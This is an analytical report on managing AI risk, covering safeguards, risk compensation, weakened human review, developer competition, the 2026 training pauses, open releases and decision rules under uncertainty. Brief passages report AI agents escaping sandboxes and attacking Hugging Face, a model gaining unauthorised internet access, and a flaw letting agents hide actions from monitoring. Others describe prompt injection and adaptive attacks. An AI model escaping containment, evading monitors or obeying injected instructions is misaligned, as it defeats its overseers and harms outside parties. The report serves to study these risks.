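Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly combine a safety-trained model with filters on its inputs and outputs, which prevents many accidental harms. One common measure of safeguards is how often they fail to stop "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. By developers' own figures, the share of these attacks that succeed within ten attempts fell between models released in May 2024 and those released in August 2025, but Bengio and colleagues still call the share relatively high.

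Allowing ten attempts makes the test harder for safeguards to pass, but real attackers can make more. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99.996% chance in a thousand. Safeguards that spot and block persistent attackers can therefore matter as much as those that judge single messages.

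Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that filters on inputs and outputs cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%, about the same miss rate as one layer in the arithmetic above. The filters raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. But in a public challenge that February, four people got past all eight levels within a week.

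A defence can look better than it is when it is tested only against a fixed set of attacks, because later attackers can adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

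Other safeguards have different limits, according to Bengio and colleagues. A human reviewer can overrule the system, but people often trust automated advice too much, and many decisions come too fast for them to check. Keeping an agent in a "sandbox", a closed environment meant to stop it from affecting the outside world, is effective but rules out useful tasks. It also fails if the agent gets out, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

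Models that anyone can download are the hardest to protect. A user can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. By one estimate, removing dangerous material from the training data protects against harmful retraining ten times better than defences added later, but it can make the model worse at useful work.

Safeguards that stop 95% of attacks are useful against scams and insults, where each success does limited harm, but they are far from adequate where a single success could kill thousands of people. They are also less relevant to the slow, diffuse harms that Bengio and colleagues call systemic, such as people losing the habit of thinking for themselves, because those harms involve no dangerous request for a filter to block. There is also no accepted standard for how much protection is enough. Ziosi and colleagues find that most standards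 for managing AI risk predate the most capable models, and that some newer practices may undermine established ones.

### How flying became so safe

Commercial aviation is the best evidence that people can make a complicated and dangerous technology very safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, calculated that a passenger's risk of dying fell 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Over the same period, aircraft became more complex and relied more on software.

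Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, attribute part of aviation's safety to how the industry models its risks. Like the four other industries they examined, aviation combines probability estimates with firm rules against certain outcomes. For example, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers can show that an aircraft meets this rule because people designed its parts and know what each is for. AI developers can't do the same for a large model, because its inner workings come from an automated training process that nobody fully understands.

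Aviation engineers also learned to check that their safeguards were independent. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, which ran close together in the tail. The crew lost their normal controls, and 112 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. The manufacturer then added a device to stop all the fluid from draining out after similar damage. Knight and Leveson had recommended a similar approach for software in 1986, urging programmers to look deliberately for common weaknesses instead of relying on chance to avoid them.

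Aviation also benefits from investigators outside the airlines, who examine each serious crash and publish their findings. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, usually without penalty, so airlines can learn from near misses as well as crashes. An aircraft design stays in service for decades, long enough for the lessons of one crash to prevent others, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months.

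Most importantly, one aircraft's crash doesn't usually cause others. An aircraft may be tightly coupled inside, but air traffic controllers keep it well apart from other aircraft, so Perrow's theory gives less reason to expect a disaster across the whole system. The aviation industry could therefore learn from many separate accidents, each terrible but limited. The AI industry might not get that chance with a model that serves thousands of firms at once, because the model's first serious failure could affect all of them.

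Regulators can also ground an aircraft. Within days of the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, they had grounded the plane worldwide, and US airlines could not carry passengers on it again for more than 20 months. The developer of an AI model that runs on its own servers could withdraw it even faster, although customers who depended on it would need a replacement. If people have already downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw their copies.

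## How do people, firms and markets weaken risk reduction?

A safeguard that works as designed can still reduce risk less than expected, because people and firms respond to it. They may use the safer system more, check its output less, or drop a costly precaution that their competitors don't take. They may also come to rely on the system too heavily to switch it off. Most of these responses remove part of a safeguard's benefit, but under some conditions they can remove all of it.

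### More use of a safer system

Total harm depends on how much people use a system as well as on how safe each use is:

total harm = number of uses × average harm per use

If a safeguard halves the harm per use and people then use the system three times as much, total harm is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times its old level. More generally, a safeguard that cuts harm per use by a fraction r stops reducing total harm once use has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − r). That factor is 2 for a safeguard that halves harm per use and 10 for one that cuts it by 90%.

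A rise in total harm doesn't prove that the safeguard backfired. If use would have doubled anyway because the system became cheaper, total harm would also have doubled without the safeguard. With the safeguard, it rose by only half, so the safeguard prevented a quarter of the harm that would otherwise have occurred. The extra uses presumably also benefited some people.

Economists call this kind of response risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman. In the mid to late 1960s the US government required several safety features in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman compared road deaths with an estimate of how many there would have been without the rules, and found no reduction. His *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) argued that drivers had responded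 by taking more risks. According to Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Peltzman argued that the rules saved people inside cars at the expense of people outside them.

Later studies mostly found a smaller offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) concluded that wearing seat belts reduced deaths overall, though by much less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless.

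Peltzman has since called his seat-belt research "primitive". In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he adds that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the effect. He also says he never advised anyone against wearing a belt.

One study, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, did find a complete offset. It estimates that safety improvements in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. This makes sense because a racing driver's job is to use any margin of safety to go faster, whereas an ordinary commuter gains little by arriving two minutes earlier.

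Nobody has measured the offset for AI safeguards. It could well be larger than the offset on ordinary roads, because a firm that saves money on every task it hands to an AI system gains from using it more, much as a racing driver gains from driving faster. AI use can also grow much faster than driving. Few people would drive three times as far because their car had a better seat belt, but a firm can easily run an AI agent a million times instead of a thousand. This growth could cancel a safeguard's whole benefit if fear of harm is the main limit on use, but the safeguard should keep most of its benefit if the limit is price or usefulness.

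### Reliance on human review

Many organisations rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, makes that person less effective. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

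If an AI system is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer who reads carefully catches 80% of its errors, 1% of cases still go wrong. If the reviewer reads only half of the cases and approves the rest unread, 3% go wrong. That is still better than no review, but if a person working alone would have made mistakes in only 2% of cases, the organisation has made its process less accurate and may not know it.

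Bengio and colleagues report that the size of the bias varies with the task, the software's design and how accountable people feel for the result. Making users think slowly and deliberately helps. Some researchers also suggest "reliance drills", which check whether staff depend too much on AI. These remedies take time, though, and organisations usually buy these systems to save time.

The best evidence on how review changes when AI speeds up work comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company merges them into the product. The average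 active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI's exact contribution is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it, but the study's main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5.

Review did not keep up. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
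|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of the total. People were checking much less, but there was little sign of it in the merge rate or the revert rate.

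The merge rate is a weak measure of quality, because it would also be high if reviewers approved nearly everything without checking it carefully. The revert rate is more informative. If thinner review had let in a lot of code that plainly broke the product, reverts should have jumped, and they didn't. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that it can't rule out hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain.

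A flat revert rate also can't show that review is as good as before, because the rate depends on three things at once:

revert rate = d × (1 − c) × n

Here d is the share of pull requests with a defect, c is the share of those defects that reviewers catch, and n is the share of missed defects that somebody later notices and undoes. With d at 4% and both c and n at 50%, the revert rate is 1%. The rate is still 1% if AI writes cleaner code, lowering d to 2.5%, but hurried reviewers catch only 20% of the defects. It is also 1% if d doubles to 8% but n halves to 25%. A security flaw that nobody discovers for two years doesn't cause a revert in the meantime.

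The difference in how many defects reviewers catch matters if the AI's code gets worse. If 10% of pull requests suddenly contained a defect, reviewers who catch half of the defects would let them through in 5% of pull requests, while reviewers who catch a fifth would let them through in 8%.

The share of changes that a company reverts can also fall while the number rises. By April 2026, He and colleagues estimate, pull requests per developer at the company had grown by 80% and reverts per developer by 40%, so the share reverted had dropped by about a fifth.

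The fall in review at this company seems to be due more to overload than to misplaced trust. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as written by AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and received slightly more comments. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others (the median gap was 8.1 percentage points), but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests made by a person with AI help were closed without any explicit review.

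Automation bias and overload usually make human review less effective, but it still has some benefit. That benefit almost disappears when people approve work without reading it. An AI reviewer may restore only part of what is lost, since models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Competition between developers

A developer that delays a model for safety pays the full cost of the delay, while everyone the model might have harmed shares the benefit. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes this as a public-goods problem, in which each firm has a reason to let others pay for caution. If a delay costs a developer $1 billion in sales and prevents $10 billion of expected harm, society gains $9 billion. But if the developer would bear only 5% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the delay saves it just $500 million, for a net loss of $500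 million.

Customers can also offset a reduction in risk by switching to a rival developer. Suppose five developers each account for a fifth of the total risk, and one withdraws its model. If none of its customers replace it, the total risk falls by 20%. If half of them switch to equally risky rivals, it falls by 10%. If that half switch to a rival whose model is twice as risky, the total risk stays the same.

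In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that under the revised policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The example of the five developers supports this change, because a pause by a careful firm may achieve nothing if a careless one takes its place. But if every developer reasons this way, nobody stops. Mengesha also cites climate-game experiments in which people who wanted a common defence to succeed stopped contributing to it when they were unsure where the danger began, and AI developers are at least as unsure.

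### The pauses of 2026

Despite competition, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 after one of them gained unauthorised access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their isolated environments. The agents found several ways out, which the company says it has closed.

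Training at OpenAI resumed on 1 October without internet access. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

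Anthropic's delay is longer and was still in force in early December. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January at the earliest. The delay is meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that customers keep access to the current models and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026) reports that the company has also suspended the public release of new frontier models and will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its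 progress by January.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week pause in pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The time lost is probably somewhat less than six weeks. According to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

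Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to improve later models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei, the company's chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and rivals, though Amodei says it may get longer.

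The companies gave something up when they made these decisions, which makes the decisions better evidence of caution than a promise. But each company decides for itself when to stop and when to start again, and nobody outside can yet say how much the pauses reduced the risk. The February revision showed that a company can withdraw a written pledge, and it can end a voluntary pause even more easily. So far, competition has led both companies to shorten their precautions but not to abandon them. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that all developers comply.

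### Releases that nobody can recall

Some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, remove the chance to correct a mistake later. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take down a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but that determined people will find or keep a copy. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and the products firms built on the old version have the same flaws.

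Once a model is openly released, safeguards that depend on the developer's control, such as filters and account bans, offer almost no protection against a motivated attacker. Open release can also make other companies' safeguards less useful. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a company that keeps a dangerous ability behind filters may only delay the release of a similar downloadable model by about a year.

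Open release also has large benefits. Researchers can examine a model directly and find flaws that its developer missed. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and people can adapt it to languages that big companies neglect. Open release may also reduce systemic risk, because a bank that runs its own copy doesn't depend on a vendor's servers or update schedule.

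Supporters also argue that open release gives more people the means to defend themselves. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep smaller malicious groups in check. AI can help defenders. While testing its own security, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by much of the web, and Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions.

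Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably varies with the kind of harm. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but its users then have to install the fix. The underlying error in Brotli was corrected in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but no new version came out for months. Defence against a new pathogen is much slower, because it may require a vaccine that takes a year to develop and produce. The case for spreading defensive tools is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues regard the overall balance between attackers and defenders as uncertain.

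One common proposal is to judge each open model by its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to what is already available. This avoids blaming a new model for information that anyone could find in a library. But if each release raises the risk by 2% over the one before, every release looks harmless, and the risk still doubles after 35 of them.

### Systems that become costly to withdraw

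Even a model that runs only on its developer's servers becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. In April 2025 OpenAI was trying to stop GPT-4o from flattering people. When it replaced the model with GPT-5 in ChatGPT that August, so many users objected that within days it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

Dependence also weakens the skills that people would need to manage without the system. Bengio and colleagues cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors who look for growths in the bowel at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors detected at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4%, about a fifth lower. The study compared two periods and did not assign patients at random, so a difference between the patients may explain part of the drop.

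The software company that He and colleagues studied would face a similar problem. AI was writing about 90% of its pull requests by April 2026. If the company had to turn the tools off, its developers would lose much of their speed and would have to maintain a lot of code nobody had read closely.

As an AI system becomes more expensive to withdraw, its owner needs stronger evidence of danger to justify switching it off. The owner will therefore wait much longer to do so, even if the off switch still works as well as it did on the first day. If a system might cause $1 billion of harm and switching it off in its first month costs $10 million, doing so makes sense once the chance of that harm exceeds 1%. If three years of dependence have raised the cost to $200 million, the chance has to exceed 20%.

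Dependence on a system reduces the benefit of being able to withdraw it but does not eliminate that benefit, and organisations can limit the reduction. For example, a bank could keep some trained reviewers and run without its payment screener for one day every few months. It would pay a little each year for staff it seldom needs, but it could act on a warning that a more dependent bank would have to ignore.

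## How can decisions be made when the estimates are unreliable?

People who can't trust a probability can still use a decision rule that doesn't need one, test their plans against many possible futures, lean towards caution, or prepare to recover from harm they failed to foresee. These approaches still require judgements, such as which futures to consider and what counts as an acceptable result. Most current laws and company policies on AI set no numerical limit on risk and are based instead on what a model can do.

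### One choice under three rules

Suppose a government is deciding whether its public services may use a new AI system. It can allow broad deployment immediately, staged deployment to a few offices at a time, or no deployment. Officials describe two futures, a benign one in which the system works and a severe one in which it has a hidden flaw, and score the results on a single scale of benefit and harm.

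| Option | Benign future | Severe future | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad deployment | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staged deployment | 70 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The standard approach weights each result by its probability. If p is the chance of the severe future, the expected values are

broad deployment: 100 − 1,100p

staged deployment: 70 − 130p

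no deployment: 0

Broad deployment is best if p is below about 3.1%, staged deployment from there up to about 54%, and no deployment above that. A rough estimate is sometimes enough, since officials who disagree about whether p is 5% or 50% should still agree on staged deployment. But a gap between 0.1% and 10%, like the one between the two equally credible models discussed earlier, changes the best choice from broad to staged deployment.

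The statistician Abraham Wald studied "maximin", a rule that ignores probabilities and picks the option with the best worst case. Here, the government would choose no deployment. It would make the same choice if the severe future had a one-in-a-billion chance, or if the benefit in the benign future were a million instead of 100. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), on the economics of climate change, describes such decisions as often too conservative.

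Leonard Savage proposed a well-known decision rule, "minimax regret", that doesn't use probabilities, although he insisted that people always have them. An option's regret in a given future is the gap between its result and the best result any option could have achieved there. Staged deployment has a regret of 60 in the severe future, where the best available result is 0, and 30 in the benign future, where the best is 100. Under minimax regret, the government picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is staged deployment. People sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that the two lead to the same choice only in special cases.

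Wald's and Savage's rules don't need a value for p, but both depend heavily on which futures the officials list. Suppose someone adds a future in which even staged deployment goes badly wrong and scores −300, while broad deployment scores −1,000. The largest regret for staged deployment rises to 300, so minimax regret now favours no deployment. Then someone else adds a future in which the system is a huge success, worth 400 with broad deployment and 280 with staged. The largest regret for no deployment rises to 400, so the rule favours staged deployment again. The recommendation has changed twice, though nobody has said how likely either new future is. Expected value would give a far-fetched future a tiny weight, so adding one with a modest loss could do little to change the result.

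Maximin also has a weak point, the assumption that no deployment always scores 0. Officials might think that public services without AI could be unable to resist AI-assisted attacks. If they score that future at −100 for no deployment and −40 for staged deployment, maximin favours staged deployment.

Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, observes that all three rules presuppose a finished table of options, futures and results, and that philosophers have written much more about how to choose from such a table than about how to draw it up. Decision theory deals with what *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls "known unknowns", so a future that nobody has listed can't affect the choice under any of the rules.

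### Robust Decision Making

The best-known method for drawing up the table grew out of arguments at RAND, a US policy research organisation, about computer models of war. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict how the fighting would go. The modellers declined and said their models were for insight, not prediction. Robert Lempert and his colleagues later developed Robust Decision Making (RDM), which uses models to find weaknesses in a plan rather than to forecast.

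The vendor of the payment screener could use it to decide how to send an update to its forty banks. The first step is to frame the choice. The vendor and the banks agree on their goals, such as stopping fraud without delaying more than 1% of salaries. They list the options, which might be updating every bank overnight or trying the update at two banks for a week. They also list what they are unsure of, such as how soon a flaw would become apparent and how quickly a bank could return to the old version.

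Next, a computer tests each option against thousands of combinations of these unknowns. Each combination is one possible future, and the computer records whether the option met the goals in that future.

Analysts then look for what the failures have in common, usually with an algorithm that searches for the few conditions that best separate failures from successes. They might find that the week-long trial works well unless the flaw affects only salaries, because most employers pay salaries once a month and the trial may not include a payday.

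Finally, the vendor revises the plan and runs it again. It could extend the trial to cover a payday, and arrange for banks to switch back automatically if the screener holds more than 2% of salary payments. The automatic switch makes the plan adaptive, because the vendor decides in advance what to watch for and how to respond. However, a longer trial would leave the other 38 banks with the older fraud protection for several more weeks. RDM helps the vendor and the banks see this tradeoff, but it doesn't determine whether the longer trial is worth it.

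Nobody had to estimate the chance of a faulty update. If a weak spot remains, people may still have to judge whether a failure there is likely enough to matter, but that question is narrower than the one they started with.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes an early study by Robalino and Lempert (2000) on whether governments should add subsidies for clean technology to a carbon tax. The study simulated an economy of people choosing between technologies, using 1,611 combinations of values for the unknowns. Taxes and subsidies together could do better than a tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the new technologies became much cheaper as more people adopted them or people could learn by trying them. People who disagree about subsidies can examine those conditions together.

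Analysts can also start with an existing plan and work out which conditions would make it fail. Helgeson describes how Brown and colleagues (2012) did this for Boston's reservoirs, with the goal of fully meeting demand in at least 95% of years. They calculated which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the current reservoirs miss that goal. Climate scientists then had to judge only whether the region would be too dry, which is easier than forecasting its climate in detail. The drawback is that "too dry" covers both mild and severe shortages.

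*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that analysis based on predictions can undermine trust when surprises are certain to come. Opponents of a policy can attack the forecast behind it, even if the policy would have made sense under many other forecasts.

### Do robust choices hide probabilities?

RDM's developers recommend a strategy that does reasonably well across a wide range of plausible futures, even if another strategy would be best in some of them. Mogensen and Thorstad ask what "a wide range" means. Anyone who says that a plan works in more futures than its rival, or under more of the plausible probabilities, needs a way to count those futures or probabilities. Counting them equally looks a lot like treating them as equally likely.

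Suppose government officials think that p could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and prefer the option that is best over more of that range. Broad deployment is best up to 3.1%, and staged deployment is best above that. If the officials measure the range in percentage points, staged deployment is best over about 70% of it. If they measure it in powers of ten, so that the stretch from 0.1% to 1% is as long as the one from 1% to 10%, broad deployment is best over about 75% of it. The officials' choice of scale therefore determines which option they prefer, even though they haven't chosen a probability.

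Mogensen and Thorstad consider a possible answer to the charge that RDM brings probabilities in "via the backdoor". If the evidence is too poor to support any single probability, the officials' range isn't a list of candidates for the correct one, and a measure of the range isn't a probability either. But writers on RDM often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The answer also fails when analysts count futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one of those futures will happen, and Mogensen and Thorstad think the charge is harder to escape in that case.

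Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for a result that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon defended doing so when options turn up one at a time and searching for a better one takes time and effort, but his defense doesn't apply when all the options are already available to compare. Taken literally, the advice would even allow a plan that is worse than another in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest only ruling out options that aren't good enough, then choosing among the rest on other grounds.

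They also offer a more positive argument based on elections, treating each plausible probability as a voter. If 60% of voters prefer a tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, the combined policy wins. But if someone splits it into two versions with different subsidies, and its supporters divide evenly, the tax alone wins with 40% against 30% each. Letting voters approve every option they find acceptable avoids this problem, and looking for widely acceptable results works in roughly the same way.

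The argument works only if the standard for "acceptable" is fixed. Analysts who use RDM often measure acceptability by regret, which depends on the list of options. Suppose the government adds a fourth option, a crash programme of defences that scores −200 in the benign future and 50 in the severe one. Nobody would pick it, because its largest regret is 300. But the best result in the severe future is now 50, so the largest regret for staged deployment rises to 110, above the 100 for no deployment. Adding the programme has therefore changed the choice from staged deployment to no deployment.

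Lempert and his co-authors defended using regret to compare choices because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight, and for catastrophes they prefer an absolute standard. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have stopped it, nobody would have anything to regret, but it would still be a catastrophe. An absolute standard seems right for AI as well. A government that cares about preventing mass death should set a limit on deaths, whatever its other options.

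A fixed standard makes the officials' choice easier, but they then have to decide what the standard should be. If an expected value of 20 is acceptable, staged deployment passes over the whole range from 0.1% to 10%, while broad deployment fails above 7.3%, so the scale no longer matters. If the standard is 75, staged deployment never passes, and broad deployment passes only up to 2.3%. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that other voting methods might be better still, and they note that RDM is too new to have a track record on decisions that play out over decades.

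### Few applications to AI

Planners have used these methods for water supply, flood protection and defence, but planning across many futures "has yet to be applied seriously to AI" (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*). The usual alternative is to rank dangers by likelihood and prepare for those at the top. Influenza headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans didn't anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms. The UK's assessment also leaves out new risks that are more than two years away or that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years, but nobody can reliably tell whether an AI catastrophe is that unlikely.

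Their pilot covers four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. They wrote the scenarios to be as varied as possible rather than to be likely. They then rated the abilities a government would need in each, such as containing a system already in use. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came top under nearly every ranking rule they tried. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of the scenarios and containing deployed systems in 32%.

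If different rules usually led to the same priorities, a government could act before settling how much risk it was willing to accept. The pilot is too small to show that they do. Mengesha and colleagues did the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of 65 abilities, and rated each at most twice. They say they consider their ranking tentative.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies minimax regret to how AI developers should divide their computing power. It considers 13 possible technologies without assigning them probabilities, and measures regret as the extra chance of catastrophe compared with a developer who knew which technology was real. But it keeps the functions that describe the underlying hazard fixed across all 13, so its answer is robust only to the uncertainties it varies. The forum post *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai* only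 proposes software that would test AI policies against thousands of scenarios.

### The case for precaution

Someone who takes catastrophe seriously may think that even a small chance of a bad enough outcome should decide the matter, regardless of the analysis above. The economist Martin Weitzman expressed this intuition mathematically in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), and his result became known as the "dismal theorem".

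It combines two assumptions. The first is that the probability of disaster has a heavy tail, which Weitzman thought likely when people have only limited data about how variable a system is. The second is that people value an extra dollar more as they get poorer, without limit. Suppose each tenfold fall in people's consumption is a tenth as likely as the one before, and each makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable. The contribution to the expected value of that dollar is then multiplied by

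1/10 × 100 = 10

at every step. The total has no upper limit, so society should give up almost anything today to leave slightly more for the worst futures. If each tenfold fall were only a thousandth as likely as the one before, each contribution would be a tenth of the previous one and the total would be finite. Nobody has enough data on extreme disasters to tell which is true. Weitzman's paper was about the climate, but it listed runaway computer systems among other dangers that might deserve the same treatment.

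William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but that the theorem held only under limited conditions. It requires people to be willing to pay an unlimited amount to avoid a tiny chance of losing everything. Real societies aren't willing to do that, as they spend some money looking for dangerous asteroids but nowhere near all they have. If we put any finite value on survival, the expected loss is finite.

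Weitzman had already accepted that some such limit was necessary, but he replied that the result then depends on the limit, which people can only guess. Both points seem correct to me for climate, and more so for AI, where there is even less data. I don't think the theorem justifies unlimited spending, but it does make an analysis that leaves out the tail hard to defend.

Precaution can also do harm. A year's delay to a system that helps doctors find cancers would leave some cancers undetected. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including regulation, because each carries some risk. The same problem affects the dismal theorem. If AI could cause a catastrophe but might also help to stop one, such as a pandemic, the expected loss is unlimited whether or not we deploy it, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer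 either choice. The case for caution is stronger when the possible losses differ, for example when a delay would lose a year of ordinary benefits but a mistake would be permanent.

### The evidence dilemma

AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applied it to loss of control over AI. If progress is very fast and models behave deceptively, waiting until the danger is clear may not leave enough time to prepare. However, preparations cost money, and the danger may never appear.

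Waiting is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to produce an answer. Suppose p is 10% in the government's original choice. Staged deployment then has the highest expected value, 57. If officials could find out which future they were in before deciding, they would deploy broadly in the benign one and not at all in the severe one. That would raise the expected value to 90, so the information is worth 33. If waiting a year reduces the expected value by 10, it makes sense only when the chance of getting a clear answer that year is above about 30%. Unlike simply waiting, staged deployment also produces some of the evidence while people benefit from the system.

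People can demand more evidence as a way to avoid acting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares some current arguments with those over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for better evidence helped to protect industries from regulation. That history doesn't show that anyone who asks for evidence about AI is acting in bad faith, and there is often very little evidence. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulation should first aim to find and study the risks, and they set out 15 goals for doing so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that well-designed policy can help evidence accumulate faster.

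This seems the best response to the dilemma, because a duty to report incidents imposes little burden and is useful whether the risk turns out to be large or small. It won't be enough if the first clear evidence is itself a catastrophe. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) therefore recommends that governments also be able to act early, expand their measures quickly and adapt them as conditions change.

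### Resilience

Resilience is the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. It needs fewer forecasts than prevention because the same preparation often works against many causes. Suppose a bank pays $2 million a year to keep a fallback for its payment screener, and this shortens an outage from five days to one. If each day of an outage costs $10 million, the fallback saves $40 million per outage and pays for itself if outages happen more than once in 20 years. The bank doesn't need to know whether the next outage will come from a bad update, an attack or the vendor's bankruptcy. It still needs a rough estimate of how often outages happen from any cause, but its own records will help with that.

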